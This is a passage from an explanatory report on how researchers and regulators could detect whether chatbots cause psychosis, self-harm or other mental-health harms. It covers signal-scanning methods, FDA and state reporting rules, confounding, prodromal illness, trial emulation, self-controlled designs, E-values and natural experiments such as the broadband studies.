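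But searching everywhere makes chance findings much more common. For one group chosen in advance, a score of 4.8 or more would arise by chance roughly once in 1,000 times. A scan may cover several thousand codes and groups, so it would produce a few scores that high even if the app were harmless. To allow for this, the program generates perhaps 999 random datasets in which the app has no effect, scans each one and records its highest score. The real data's highest score counts as a signal at the 5% level only if fewer than 50 of the random datasets exceed it, so a score of 4.8 would probably not count.

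Confounding can also distort a scan's results. If depressed people are more likely to start using the app, the scan will find more depression, antidepressant use and self-harm among users, even if the app causes none of it. To reduce this problem, Sentinel's analysts often match users with similar patients first, or compare different periods in the same person's life. Comparing periods works well for a reaction that follows a vaccine within days, but poorly for a harm that builds up over a year, because there may be no clear point at which the risk begins or ends.

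### What chatbots lack

General chatbots lack most of what these methods depend on.

| Method | What it needs | What is missing for a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio | A named product, and reports about other products for comparison | A shared database; often the model version |
| Background-rate comparison | The number of users by age and sex, and the rate of illness without chatbots | Detailed user counts; soon, perhaps, a large group of non-users |
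| Sequential testing | A code that identifies users, a start date and a reliable expected number | The code and the date |
| Tree-based scanning | The same, and diagnoses in a standard hierarchy | The code and the date; the diagnoses already exist |

The product code matters most. Every prescription drug in the United States has a National Drug Code, which pharmacies put on their claims, but general chatbots have no equivalent.

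Without a start date, analysts cannot work out how long each person was at risk.

Companies could more easily provide a count of users, since they already have one. Morrin and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly users, but we can't tell from a worldwide total how many are 22-year-olds in Ohio. If companies published monthly users by age group, country and model version, background-rate comparisons would become much more informative without identifying anyone.

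The hardest problem to fix may be that chatbots keep changing. A tablet sold in December contains the same drug as one sold in January, so a year of data can be analysed together. A chatbot's maker may replace the model several times a year. If one version caused harm for three months and the next did not, a yearly total might hide the harm. Analysing each version separately would avoid this but leave far fewer events in each analysis.

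### Who has to report a harm?

If Joanne had become psychotic after taking a new drug, its manufacturer would have had to tell FDA once it heard about her case. The maker of her chatbot has no such duty. For medical devices, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain harms and malfunctions, according to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). FDA encourages clinicians, patients and families to report serious problems but does not require them to.

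All of this applies only if the product is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease is not a device. Some other software meets the definition, but FDA considers the risk so low that it does not intend to enforce the rules. One of its examples is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to psychiatric patients when they feel anxious. Most mental health apps on sale are wellness products that FDA has never reviewed.

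FDA revised its policy on wellness products in January 2026. The policy covers claims about managing stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by the app company Veisund. Two chatbots could therefore give the same replies and cause the same harm, but only a maker that had advertised its chatbot as a treatment would have a duty to report.

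### The advisory committee's view

FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about monitoring on 6 November 2025, at a meeting on mental health devices that use generative AI. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that widely available AI tools were outside the meeting's scope. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

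Its members wanted strong monitoring after release because the underlying models keep changing. They asked for checks on whether performance drifts, records of how much patients use the device and whether they overuse it, and clear ways for clinicians and patients to report harm. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the data should follow trends over time and that the prescriber should be able to see how the patient uses the device. It suggests collecting data on engagement, adherence and symptoms.

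This would be a big improvement on what exists for chatbots now, and the records of use would supply the start dates and amounts of use that claims lack. But an app can collect most of these data only while the patient is still using it. Someone who goes into hospital may stop logging in, and the developer could not tell her from a satisfied user who no longer needed help. Neither summary proposes collecting hospital admissions or insurance claims. However, Bradley Karlin, who spoke about insurers' views, told the committee that changes in the severity of depression show up in claims as changes in the total cost of care. If that is right, insurers have both the data to look for such harms and a financial reason to do so.

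The outside speakers disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built Therabot, argued that models change so fast that developers must test them continually while FDA audits the process. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health wanted independent organisations to take part too. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, thought it nearly impossible for an understaffed agency to evaluate products that keep changing. Two speakers from the health policy firm Healthsperien proposed a national registry of long-term outcomes. The registry seems the most useful of these ideas for detecting delayed harm, because it could keep tracking patients after they stopped using the app.

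Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, said that wellness products can remain low-risk under the existing rules and should not face overly prescriptive new ones. Zuckerman replied, in effect, that the line between wellness and treatment is artificial, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is stronger for monitoring, because a company's description of its product is a poor reason to leave harms uncounted, whether or not wellness chatbots need approval before release.

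FDA has not yet put a monitoring system for these products in place. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI, and FDA (2026) asked for public comments on monitoring after release, among other subjects. By November it had received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

There is also no authorised product to monitor. GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 that FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. FDA has cleared other psychiatric software, including Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for people with schizophrenia (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Moen notes that Motivista does not use conversational AI. The methods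 in the table above would suit an app like Motivista much better than they would suit ChatGPT, which has far more users.

### Counting referrals in California

Some American states have imposed their own reporting duties. California's law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. The definition is based on what a system can do and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it could plausibly include some general chatbots.

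From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from responding harmfully. The office will publish the data. The law does not require operators to report suicides, hospital admissions or complaints, and the reports may contain "only the information listed".

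A count of referrals is a poor measure of harm. If a company made its detection system twice as sensitive, its referrals might double while the number of suicidal users stayed the same. One user might receive ten referrals in a night, and the law does not require companies to report how many people use the product. Detection systems also miss people. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a chatbot treated a vague statement about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A company whose system often failed this way would report fewer referrals and might look safer than its competitors.

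Hanson reports that nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help, and that most of these laws require operators to report or publish total referrals. Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* explains that operators in Oregon and Washington must publish their figures online instead of sending them to a state agency. Oregon also asks operators how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, which comes closer to asking what happens over time.

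If every large company published these figures every year, they could at least show sudden changes, such as a tenfold rise in referrals after a new model is released. They would be more useful if companies also reported how many users they had and when they changed their detection systems. But the figures cover only suicide and self-harm. Joanne believed that the chatbot had chosen her for a mission, and her months of conversations would not be counted unless she also mentioned wanting to die.

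## How could researchers separate harm from the distress that leads people to chatbots?

Suppose an insurer learned which of its members used chatbots heavily, and found that they had more first episodes of psychosis than other members. It still wouldn't know whether chatbots had caused any of those episodes, because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

A modest difference in prior health between heavy chatbot users and other people is enough to produce a convincing false result. Suppose a study compares 100,000 people from each group, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. An existing condition, such as severe depression, affects 40% of the heavy users and 20% of the others, and raises the risk of a first psychotic episode from 20 to 80 per 100,000 a year.

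| | People with the condition | People without it | All first episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 40,000 people, 32 episodes | 60,000 people, 12 episodes | 44 |
| Others | 20,000 people, 16 episodes | 80,000 people, 16 episodes | 32 |

Heavy users have 44 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.38 times as many episodes, so an analyst who ignored the condition would wrongly report that heavy use raises the risk by 38%. An analyst who knows who had the condition can compare the two groups separately among people with and without it. The risk is 80 per 100,000 in both groups among people with the condition and 20 per 100,000 in both groups among people without it, so the association disappears.

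But suppose the records identify only half of the people with the condition. The other half appear healthy in the data, and there are twice as many of them among the heavy users as among the others. Adjusting for the recorded cases then lowers the ratio from 1.38 to about 1.18, and the analyst may mistake the remaining difference for an effect of chatbots.

### Which came first?

Joanne, the invented patient from Ohio, might have talked to the chatbot every night because of her earlier depression or because her psychosis was starting. She had also just lost her therapist, which could have both worsened her illness and led her to the chatbot by leaving her with nobody else to talk to. The chatbot could still have done further harm in any of these cases.

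A shared cause can be hard to see without a full history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total, and he talked to GPT-4o at length about what he believed was a spiritual awakening. About a week after the event he arrived at an emergency department with mania and grandiose delusions. His doctors think the drugs were the likelier cause. An analyst who had only his chat log and admission date would see a heavy user who became psychotic. The chatbot may still have affected his treatment, because he refused an antipsychotic and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason.

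In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) looked for a link between early symptoms and chatbot use in a much larger group. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered 21 questions about unusual experiences, such as hearing things that others don't, and how much these upset them. Buck and Maheux treated a distress score of 20 or more as a sign of elevated risk, although only a clinician can establish whether someone is at high risk of psychosis.

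Of the 846 people who had used generative AI, 241 had elevated scores. In this group, 22.0% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest (odds ratio 2.56, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83). They were also much more likely to think of a chatbot as a therapist (46.5% against 22.0%). People with elevated scores were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. The abstract lists use for more than 30 minutes among the differences, but the odds ratio for long sessions was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.08, so the survey does not establish a difference in session length.

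A quarter of the people with elevated psychosis-risk scores agreed that "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions", compared with 6% of people without elevated scores. Chatbots may have given them the idea, but someone who already feels watched will ask a chatbot about it and may find confirmation in a neutral reply. The questionnaires on psychosis risk and on AI may also partly measure the same thing, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge.

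They measured everything only once, so they cannot say whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. Their odds ratios compare counts without adjusting for sleep, drug use or anything else. They note that symptoms may lead to use, use may lead to symptoms, something else may lead to both, or all of these may happen together.

The survey is more useful for estimating how much confounding to expect. Elevated scores were found in 47% of people who used chatbots several times a day and 26% of less frequent users. These figures are close to the 40% and 20% in the invented table. If an elevated score made a first episode ten times as likely, this difference alone would give the frequent users about 1.6 times the risk of the others. Even with a larger multiplier, the ratio could not exceed about 1.8 (47% ÷ 26%). A study that found five times the risk in frequent users would therefore need another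 explanation, such as more severe symptoms among the frequent users with elevated scores.

### Illness that begins before the diagnosis

Checking that chatbot use came before the diagnosis does not rule out reverse causation, because psychosis often develops slowly. Psychiatrists call the early stage, before a full episode, the prodrome.

Arribas, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, measured how long early signs precede a diagnosis, using records from South London and Maudsley, the trust where Morrin plans to search for mentions of chatbots. They used software to search clinical notes for 65 features, mostly symptoms, in patients who were later diagnosed with a severe mental disorder. They excluded the last six months before the diagnosis, when the disorder might already have begun. Among patients with psychotic disorders, the first recorded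 sign came a median of 24 months before that cut-off, or about two and a half years before the diagnosis. The early signs were often ones that many people have without ever becoming psychotic. Depressive symptoms, for example, were among the first signs in 49% of these patients.

Psychotic symptoms also appear early. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, studied 1,545 people with a first episode at the same trust and used the same cut-off. About 86% had a psychotic symptom in their notes before the cut-off, and the first one appeared about 18 months before it on average.

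These delays may not be typical, because only patients with old notes can have a recorded prodrome. Arribas and colleagues had to leave out about 65% of the people diagnosed with severe mental disorders because they had no records from before the cut-off. Some of them may have fallen ill suddenly, which would make the usual prodrome shorter. Others may have had symptoms for years without seeking help. *What is schizophrenia* puts the first depressive symptoms even earlier, at an average of 52 months before the first hospital admission.

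A person diagnosed with psychosis in June 2026 might have started confiding in a chatbot in June 2025. If the illness followed the median course, its first sign appeared around the end of 2023, before the chatbot use began. To address this, researchers often count only exposure that began well before the diagnosis, perhaps two or three years. That works for a chemical suspected of causing cancer over decades, but for chatbots it would exclude the weeks of intense use just before admission, which worry clinicians most.

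It would also answer too narrow a question. If her illness began in 2023, the chatbot did not start it but could have turned a passing suspicion into a fixed delusion, or brought on an episode she would otherwise have avoided. Clinicians at Vanderbilt suspected that existing symptoms had worsened in 18 of their 28 cases. A better study would start with people who already have early symptoms and test whether heavy chatbot users go on to a full episode more often, or sooner, than the others.

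### Asking the same people again

The studies that come closest to separating the two have followed loneliness, depression and anxiety rather than psychosis. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months, asking how often they used chatbots for advice or company and how emotionally isolated they felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

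The result depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. They found the link in both directions using a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. They call the analysis exploratory. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). If people who became very isolated were more likely to drop out, the study could have missed the worst outcomes.

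Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn of 2022. Depression one standard deviation higher in the spring predicted dependence on AI 0.10 standard deviations higher in the autumn. Dependence on AI did not clearly predict later depression (0.02, p = 0.19). The results for anxiety were similar. Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present, but ChatGPT did not exist when they ran the first survey, and their definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri. Their finding therefore supports the idea that distress drives use, but is weak evidence that today's chatbots do no harm.

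Adolescents who are always more depressed than their classmates may also always rely more on technology, and in a simple model this stable difference can look like depression leading to dependence. In *Beyond access*, a study of internet use and depression among older adults in China, an apparent link over time vanished when the researchers separated stable differences between people from changes within each person (the estimate became −0.01). That kind of analysis needs at least three surveys, and Huang and colleagues had two.

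### Adjusting for psychiatric history

Insurance claims can supply a medical history that surveys lack, and research on hallucinogens shows how much that history can matter. In *Hallucinogen-Psychosis Associations Are Confounded by Baseline Psychiatric History*, Steinle, Shankar and Siegel used American claims from 2015 to 2019 to compare 6,184 people who had a hospital admission related to hallucinogens with 267,282 whose admission was related to other substances. They looked for psychosis diagnoses between 30 days and six months after admission.

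Before adjustment, people in the hallucinogen group were receiving psychosis diagnoses at 1.22 times the rate of the others at any given time (the hazard ratio). Adjusting for psychotic disorders diagnosed before the admission reduced the ratio to 1.12. Adjusting also for other psychiatric and drug problems, physical illness and demographic differences reduced it to 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.00). The ratio fell because 19.2% of the hallucinogen group already had a psychotic disorder, compared with 6.3% of the other group.

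In the raw data, 16.4% of the hallucinogen group and 6.6% of the other group had a later psychosis diagnosis. That ratio of about 2.5 is hard to reconcile with the unadjusted hazard ratio of 1.22, though repeat admissions may have been counted differently in the two figures. Either way, most of the raw difference seems to come from differences in prior illness.

Researchers can also miss part of that history if they check only for hospital admissions. Of the 18,131 people in the study with an earlier psychotic disorder, only 10,719 had been in hospital for it, so this check would have treated the other 7,412 as if they had never been psychotic.

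The comparison group behind the hazard ratio of 0.97 had used other drugs, some of which, such as stimulants, can also cause psychosis, so the ratio does not show that hallucinogens are harmless. *Risk for Schizophrenia Increased With ED Visits Involving Hallucinogen Use* (Gotkine, 2024) describes an Ontario study that excluded everyone with a history of psychosis and still found a higher risk of schizophrenia and related disorders after an emergency visit involving hallucinogens. That exclusion relies on diagnoses, so it misses people with an early illness that nobody has noticed.

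### How much do claims reveal about prior risk?

Insurance claims alone seem to predict self-harm risk about as well as claims combined with health records. Simon and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 15.8 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.6 million patients in seven American health systems. One set of models used the diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs recorded in claims over the previous five years. Another set also used patients' race and ethnicity and their answers to depression questionnaires, which come from health records. Both sets predicted which visits would be followed by fatal or nonfatal self-harm within 90 days, which happened after 0.6% of visits.

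The best model of each kind had an area under the curve of 0.846. This means that if you randomly picked one visit that was followed by self-harm and one that was not, the model would give the first a higher risk score 84.6% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Simon and colleagues concluded that researchers who need to account for earlier suicide risk don't have to limit themselves to databases with linked health records.

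The finding that health records added little to claims is useful for a study of chatbots, because claims cover far more people. But claims may still lack important information. *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of emergency patients, found that models based on health records scored 0.65 for attempts over the next six months, while models based on patients' own answers scored 0.77, so patients evidently know things about their risk that their records omit.

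Every patient in the 2023 study had also had at least one outpatient mental health visit. Many people who confide in chatbots may never have had one, and for them an empty claims history could mean either good health or untreated illness. A model that predicts self-harm also doesn't predict who will turn to a chatbot. To remove confounding, researchers need to measure whatever affects both chatbot use and self-harm, but insurance claims rarely include feelings such as loneliness.

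### Adjusting away a real harm

Adjusting for a condition can hide real harm if chatbots caused that condition. In the invented table, the condition could instead be severe insomnia that began after people started using chatbots heavily. If chatbots caused the additional insomnia among heavy users, the 12 additional episodes of psychosis (44 minus 32) are a real harm. But the numbers in the table are unchanged, so adjusting for insomnia still makes the association disappear, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that chatbots are safe.

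Only the order of events can distinguish the two cases. A sensible rule is therefore to adjust for what happened before the first emotional use of a chatbot, but not for later symptoms. For Joanne, that means adjusting for her antidepressant in January but not for a sleeping pill prescribed in April. The hallucinogen study may unavoidably have broken this rule, because some patients had probably used hallucinogens long before their first recorded admission, and that earlier use could have contributed to the psychotic disorders that the researchers adjusted for.

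The rule becomes harder to follow when symptoms and use affect each other. Joanne might sleep badly in March and talk to the chatbot more in April, which makes her sleep even worse in May. To estimate the effect of April's use, an analyst has to account for her sleep in March, but February's use may have affected that sleep too. A marginal structural model can handle this. At each step, it gives more weight to people whose chatbot use was unusual given their symptoms, so that symptoms no longer predict use in the weighted data. The model needs measurements of both sleep and chatbot use every few weeks. Claims don't include either, but a chat log shared with consent and a sleep tracker could together provide both.

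### A trial on paper

Randomised trials so far have been too small or too short to detect psychosis. Researchers who cannot run a large and long enough trial can still write its protocol and imitate it with existing records. This approach is called target trial emulation.

A protocol for people like Joanne might include adults aged 18 to 35 who had filled a first antidepressant prescription in the past month, had been insured for at least a year, and had no psychosis diagnosis or antipsychotic prescription in that year. One group would begin talking to a chatbot about their feelings, and the other would begin something else. Researchers would follow each person for two years from the day she began, adjust for everything recorded before that day, and count first psychosis diagnoses.

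Starting with new users matters because a sample of existing users leaves out people who have already quit. If a chatbot harms some people in their first three months and they then stop using it, a study of people who have used it for a year will miss those harms.

A fixed start date also prevents bias from the way researchers define heavy use. Suppose they define a heavy user as someone with six months of nightly conversations. Joanne went to hospital after about three months, so she would not qualify, and her psychosis would be counted in the comparison group. People would have to stay well for six months to enter the heavy-use group, which would make heavy use look protective.

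These rules fix timing errors but not differences between the people who choose each option. Drug researchers reduce those differences by comparing people who take one drug with people who take another drug prescribed for the same illness, known as an active comparator. Chatbot studies have no obvious equivalent.

| Comparison group | What they share with chatbot users | How the comparison could mislead |
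|---|---|---|
| People starting a meditation or mood-tracking app | They also looked for help on a phone | They may be less distressed |
| People starting therapy | Many have similar symptoms | They have access to care, and the therapy may protect them |
| People joining a waiting list for therapy | They want help and don't have it yet | Many may use a chatbot while they wait |
| People starting to use a chatbot only for work | They are equally willing to use AI | They may be healthier, and some will drift into emotional use |
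| People starting a different chatbot for support | They want the same thing from a similar product | A harm common to both products would be invisible |

Comparing users of two chatbots is probably the most trustworthy of these approaches, because their reasons for using a chatbot are so similar. It could show that one model is more dangerous than another, which would be valuable to regulators, but it could not show that either is safe. The hallucinogen study has the same limit, since it compared one group of drugs with others. To learn whether chatbots cause harm at all, researchers could use several comparison groups with different weaknesses. If people who start confiding in chatbots do worse than both app users and people on waiting lists, a single difference between the groups is unlikely to explain it.

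New users are also becoming harder to find, and people who first try a chatbot in 2027 may differ from those who started in 2023. Researchers could still study existing users who are new to emotional use, but they would need records showing when it began.

### Comparing a person with herself

Researchers can also use a self-controlled design, which compares people with themselves at different times. They take people who had the outcome and check whether it happened more often during periods of chatbot use than at other times. Anything that stays fixed about a person, such as her genes or childhood, cancels out, even if nobody measured it.

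Suppose 100 people each had one psychiatric emergency visit during a year, and each used a chatbot heavily for three months and lightly for nine. If use made no difference, about 25 of the visits would fall in the heavy months. Instead there are 40, with 60 in the light months:

(40 ÷ 3) ÷ (60 ÷ 9) = 2.0

Visits are twice as frequent in the heavy months, but the calculation assumes that people don't use the chatbot more because they are getting worse. Suppose 20 of the 40 people who went to hospital in a heavy month were using it heavily only because they were already becoming ill and couldn't sleep. Without their visits, there are 20 in the heavy months and 60 in the light ones. Since there are three times as many light months, the ratio is 1.0. The design controls for differences between people, but not for changes in a person's symptoms over time, which are the main concern here.

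An admission can also change how much a patient uses chatbots afterwards. Doctors treating the man who had taken psilocybin wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. If many patients stop after a first episode, the following months count as light use, but a first episode can no longer happen in them. This makes heavy use look more dangerous than it is. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the weeks before the episode only with earlier weeks. But chatbot use has been growing almost everywhere, so even a healthy person is likely to have used chatbots more last month than a year ago. Unless researchers corrected for that trend, it would also create a false link between use and episodes.

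Self-controlled designs are most useful when chatbot use changes for a reason other than illness, such as an outage or a sudden change in access.

### Testing for leftover confounding

Researchers can check any design with a negative control, a comparison in which chatbots could not have had an effect. If the analysis finds an effect there anyway, something else is distorting the results.

Researchers can start by comparing people's health records from before they used chatbots heavily. Conversations with ChatGPT in 2026 can't have caused psychiatric admissions in 2021, so if people who became heavy users in 2026 had 1.4 times as many admissions in 2021 as similar people who didn't, they were already at higher risk. This check works poorly for first episodes in young adults, because a 20-year-old in 2026 was only 15 in 2021, when any underlying risk may not yet have led to an admission.

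Researchers can also use another kind of chatbot use as a negative control. Asking a chatbot to format a spreadsheet should not cause psychosis, but it may be common among people with the same temperament or poor sleep as those who seek emotional support. Buck and Maheux's data include something close to this control. Psychosis risk scores correlated with using AI for emotional support (r = 0.33), but also with using it to automate tasks (0.15) and to learn (0.14). The two weaker correlations suggest that part of the link with emotional support has little to do with what the chatbot says about people's feelings. For example, some participants may tend to choose high answers to every question.

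A good negative control must be linked to the same distress as chatbot use but have no effect on the illness being studied, and few things meet both conditions. Heavy late-night video streaming, for example, might track insomnia well, but it could also contribute to illness by causing sleep loss. Finding no link between the control and illness is only partly reassuring, because the control might not track the type of distress that leads people to chatbots.

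The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result completely. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1, it is:

RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.37. An unmeasured condition could explain the whole association if, after accounting for everything the researchers had adjusted for, it were at least 2.37 times as common among chatbot users and made the illness at least 2.37 times as likely. If one of these links is stronger, the other can be weaker. In the invented table, the risk ratio of 1.38 has an E-value of 2.09. The condition was only twice as common among heavy users, but it could explain the whole association because it quadrupled the risk.

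Suicidal thoughts could explain a risk ratio of 1.5 for self-harm if they were linked to both chatbot use and self-harm by risk ratios of at least 2.37. Ueda and colleagues found that people with suicidal thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of heavy use of AI for mental health, and suicidal thoughts are far more than 2.4 times as common among people who go on to harm themselves. An analyst who found a risk ratio of 1.5 without measuring suicidal thoughts would therefore have little reason to blame the chatbot.

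Published results can look even weaker by this test. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% greater odds of at least moderate depression. The researchers adjusted only for sociodemographic features. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a standard approximation to the risk ratio. That gives a risk ratio of about 1.22 and an E-value of about 1.75, which a history of depression could easily exceed.

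Larger effects would be harder to attribute to confounding. A risk ratio of 5 has an E-value of about 9.5, and even a condition that nearly guaranteed psychosis would have to be at least five times as common among the users as in the comparison group to explain the whole association. General distress is unlikely to be that much more common among the users. The early stage of a psychotic episode might be, if the study defined exposure as three hours of conversation every night, because few healthy people would talk to a chatbot for that long.

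## Can sudden changes in chatbots stand in for an experiment?

Heavy chatbot users differ from other people in ways that health records rarely capture. But when a company withdraws a chatbot, all its users lose it on the same day, whether they are well or falling ill. This is a natural experiment, a change made for other reasons that creates groups or periods researchers can compare. Researchers don't need to know who used the chatbot, because they can compare illness in a whole population before and after the change.

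No published study seems to have used a sudden change in chatbots as a natural experiment with health records. *The ChatGPT Effect* compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but it counts social media posts about AI and mental health. Of 517 posts over ten years, 382 came after the release, which shows growing interest but doesn't measure illness. But researchers have used natural experiments to study how broadband internet and legal cannabis affected psychiatric care.

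### Extending a trend

Suppose a company withdrew a chatbot at the end of June. From January to June, a region's emergency departments treated 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110 young adults with psychosis, a rise of two a month. On that trend, they would have treated 112, 114 and 116 from July to September. They actually treated 106, 108 and 110, which is six fewer each month than expected, or about 5%. The withdrawal would seem to have done no good if we compared only the monthly averages before and after it, which rose from 105 to 108.

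This is an interrupted time series. Analysts usually fit an equation like this one to the monthly counts:

visits in month t = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend before the change, and T is the first month after it. D is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, c is the sudden step, and d is the change in the trend. In the example, b is 2, c is −6 and d is 0. A harm that follows quickly from chatbot use should appear mainly in c, and one that builds up over months should appear in d.

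*Pediatric Mental Health Emergency Visits During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found both a sudden change and a gradual one in the number of patients under 18 at one psychiatric emergency department. The monthly count was stable until February 2020, dropped by about 13 in March, and then rose by 3.4 each month. Those changes were easy to see because the pandemic affected everyone.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, and that nothing else simultaneously changed the number of visits or how hospitals recorded them. A longer run of data helps with the first assumption because it shows seasonal patterns that six months of data can't, but it doesn't help with the second.

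### Subtracting a comparison group

A comparison group can help with other events that happen at the same time. Suppose a regulator blocks a chatbot in one country, where psychosis visits then fall from 50 to 48 per 100,000 young adults. In a neighbouring country without a block, they rise from 40 to 44. The difference-in-differences is:

(48 − 50) − (44 − 40) = −6

Anything that adds the same number of visits in both countries cancels out, and the two don't need to start at the same rate. But the calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the block, visits in the first country would also have risen by four, to 54. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the block, so they can only check whether the two countries followed similar trends in earlier years. They must also decide whether to assume equal changes in number or in percentage. If visits would have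 risen by the same percentage (10%) instead of the same number, the first country would have reached 55, and the estimated effect would be −7.

The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the change, and no other event should affect only one of the groups.

### Broadband and disability claims

The closest precedent for a study of chatbots and insurance claims comes from Belgium. Early broadband ran over telephone lines and could not reach homes more than about 3 km from a telephone exchange. The locations of Belgium's roughly 750 exchanges were chosen decades before the internet, so apart from broadband access, living near one should have had little to do with a person's mental health.

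Fernández-Guerrico and Tojerow (2025), in *The Effect of Broadband Internet on Mental Health-Related Disability Insurance Claims*, used a 10% sample of private-sector workers aged 26 to 45 in 2000. They compared people living within 3 km of an exchange with similar people living further away, from three years before the broadband rollout began in 2001 until 2004. After the rollout, the share receiving long-term disability insurance for a mental health condition rose by 0.054 percentage points more among those near an exchange. This difference is small in absolute terms but equals 31% of the comparison group's rate. Claims for other illnesses did not change. The two groups followed similar trends before 2001. The effect was largest within 1 km, where connections were fastest.

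The difference became clear only about two years after the rollout, and it grew to 0.136 points when the researchers extended the data to 2010. A test that stopped after a few months would have missed it. Part of the delay is administrative, because Belgians spend a year on sickness benefits before they can receive long-term disability payments, so some of these people may have fallen ill within a year of getting broadband.

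The study also found that employment fell by 0.59 points near the exchanges, about ten times the rise in mental health claims. Mental illness severe enough for long-term disability can therefore explain only a small part of the lost work. Perhaps jobs were disappearing near exchanges for other reasons, and unemployment made people ill. This is less likely because Fernández-Guerrico and Tojerow matched people on pay, industry, age and sex, and allowed for different trends by type of job, but these steps don't rule it out.

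They also found more antidepressant use in municipalities with more broadband, but the antidepressant data look unreliable. The share of insured women aged 25 to 35 taking antidepressants rose from 0.7% in 2000 to 9.3% in 2005, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than in prescribing.

### Broadband and self-harm

*Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2022) examined hospital admissions in 7,937 Italian municipalities between 2001 and 2013. Connecting a town cost more if it was far from a major exchange, so nearer towns tended to get broadband sooner. Because richer towns may also have got it sooner and may differ in mental health, the researchers used only the part of each town's coverage predicted by its distance from an exchange, a technique called instrumental variables. They assumed that nothing else about being near an exchange began to affect mental health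 when broadband arrived.

They found no overall effect across the ages they studied, but a large effect among people born between 1985 and 1995. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised a town's chance of having at least one young man in hospital for self-harm in a given year by 8.3 percentage points, and its chance of having at least one young woman in hospital for self-harm by 4.6 points. Because these chances are for whole towns, we can infer little from them about how much any one person's risk rose.

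Broadband might also have taught people to recognise their symptoms and seek help, which would increase diagnoses without an increase in illness. Donati and colleagues tested this by looking at compulsory admissions, which a patient doesn't choose. These rose too, and urgent admissions rose about as much as planned ones. In towns that still had no broadband in 2005, distance from an exchange did not predict a rise in illness. A study of chatbots could use similar checks to separate harm from the effect of publicity on diagnoses.

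The size of the effect is much less certain. For depression or anxiety in young men, the distance method gave an increase of 36.7 points, but an ordinary regression gave 0.2. Donati and colleagues suggest that the ordinary estimate is too low because wealthier towns got broadband early and had less illness. They also suggest that the distance method measures the effect only in towns where distance decided when broadband arrived. Both explanations are reasonable, but the gap is so large that the result depends heavily on the assumption about distance. The journal version (Donati et al., 2025) gives the effect on the younger group as 0.08 standard deviations, which sounds much smaller because the scale is different.

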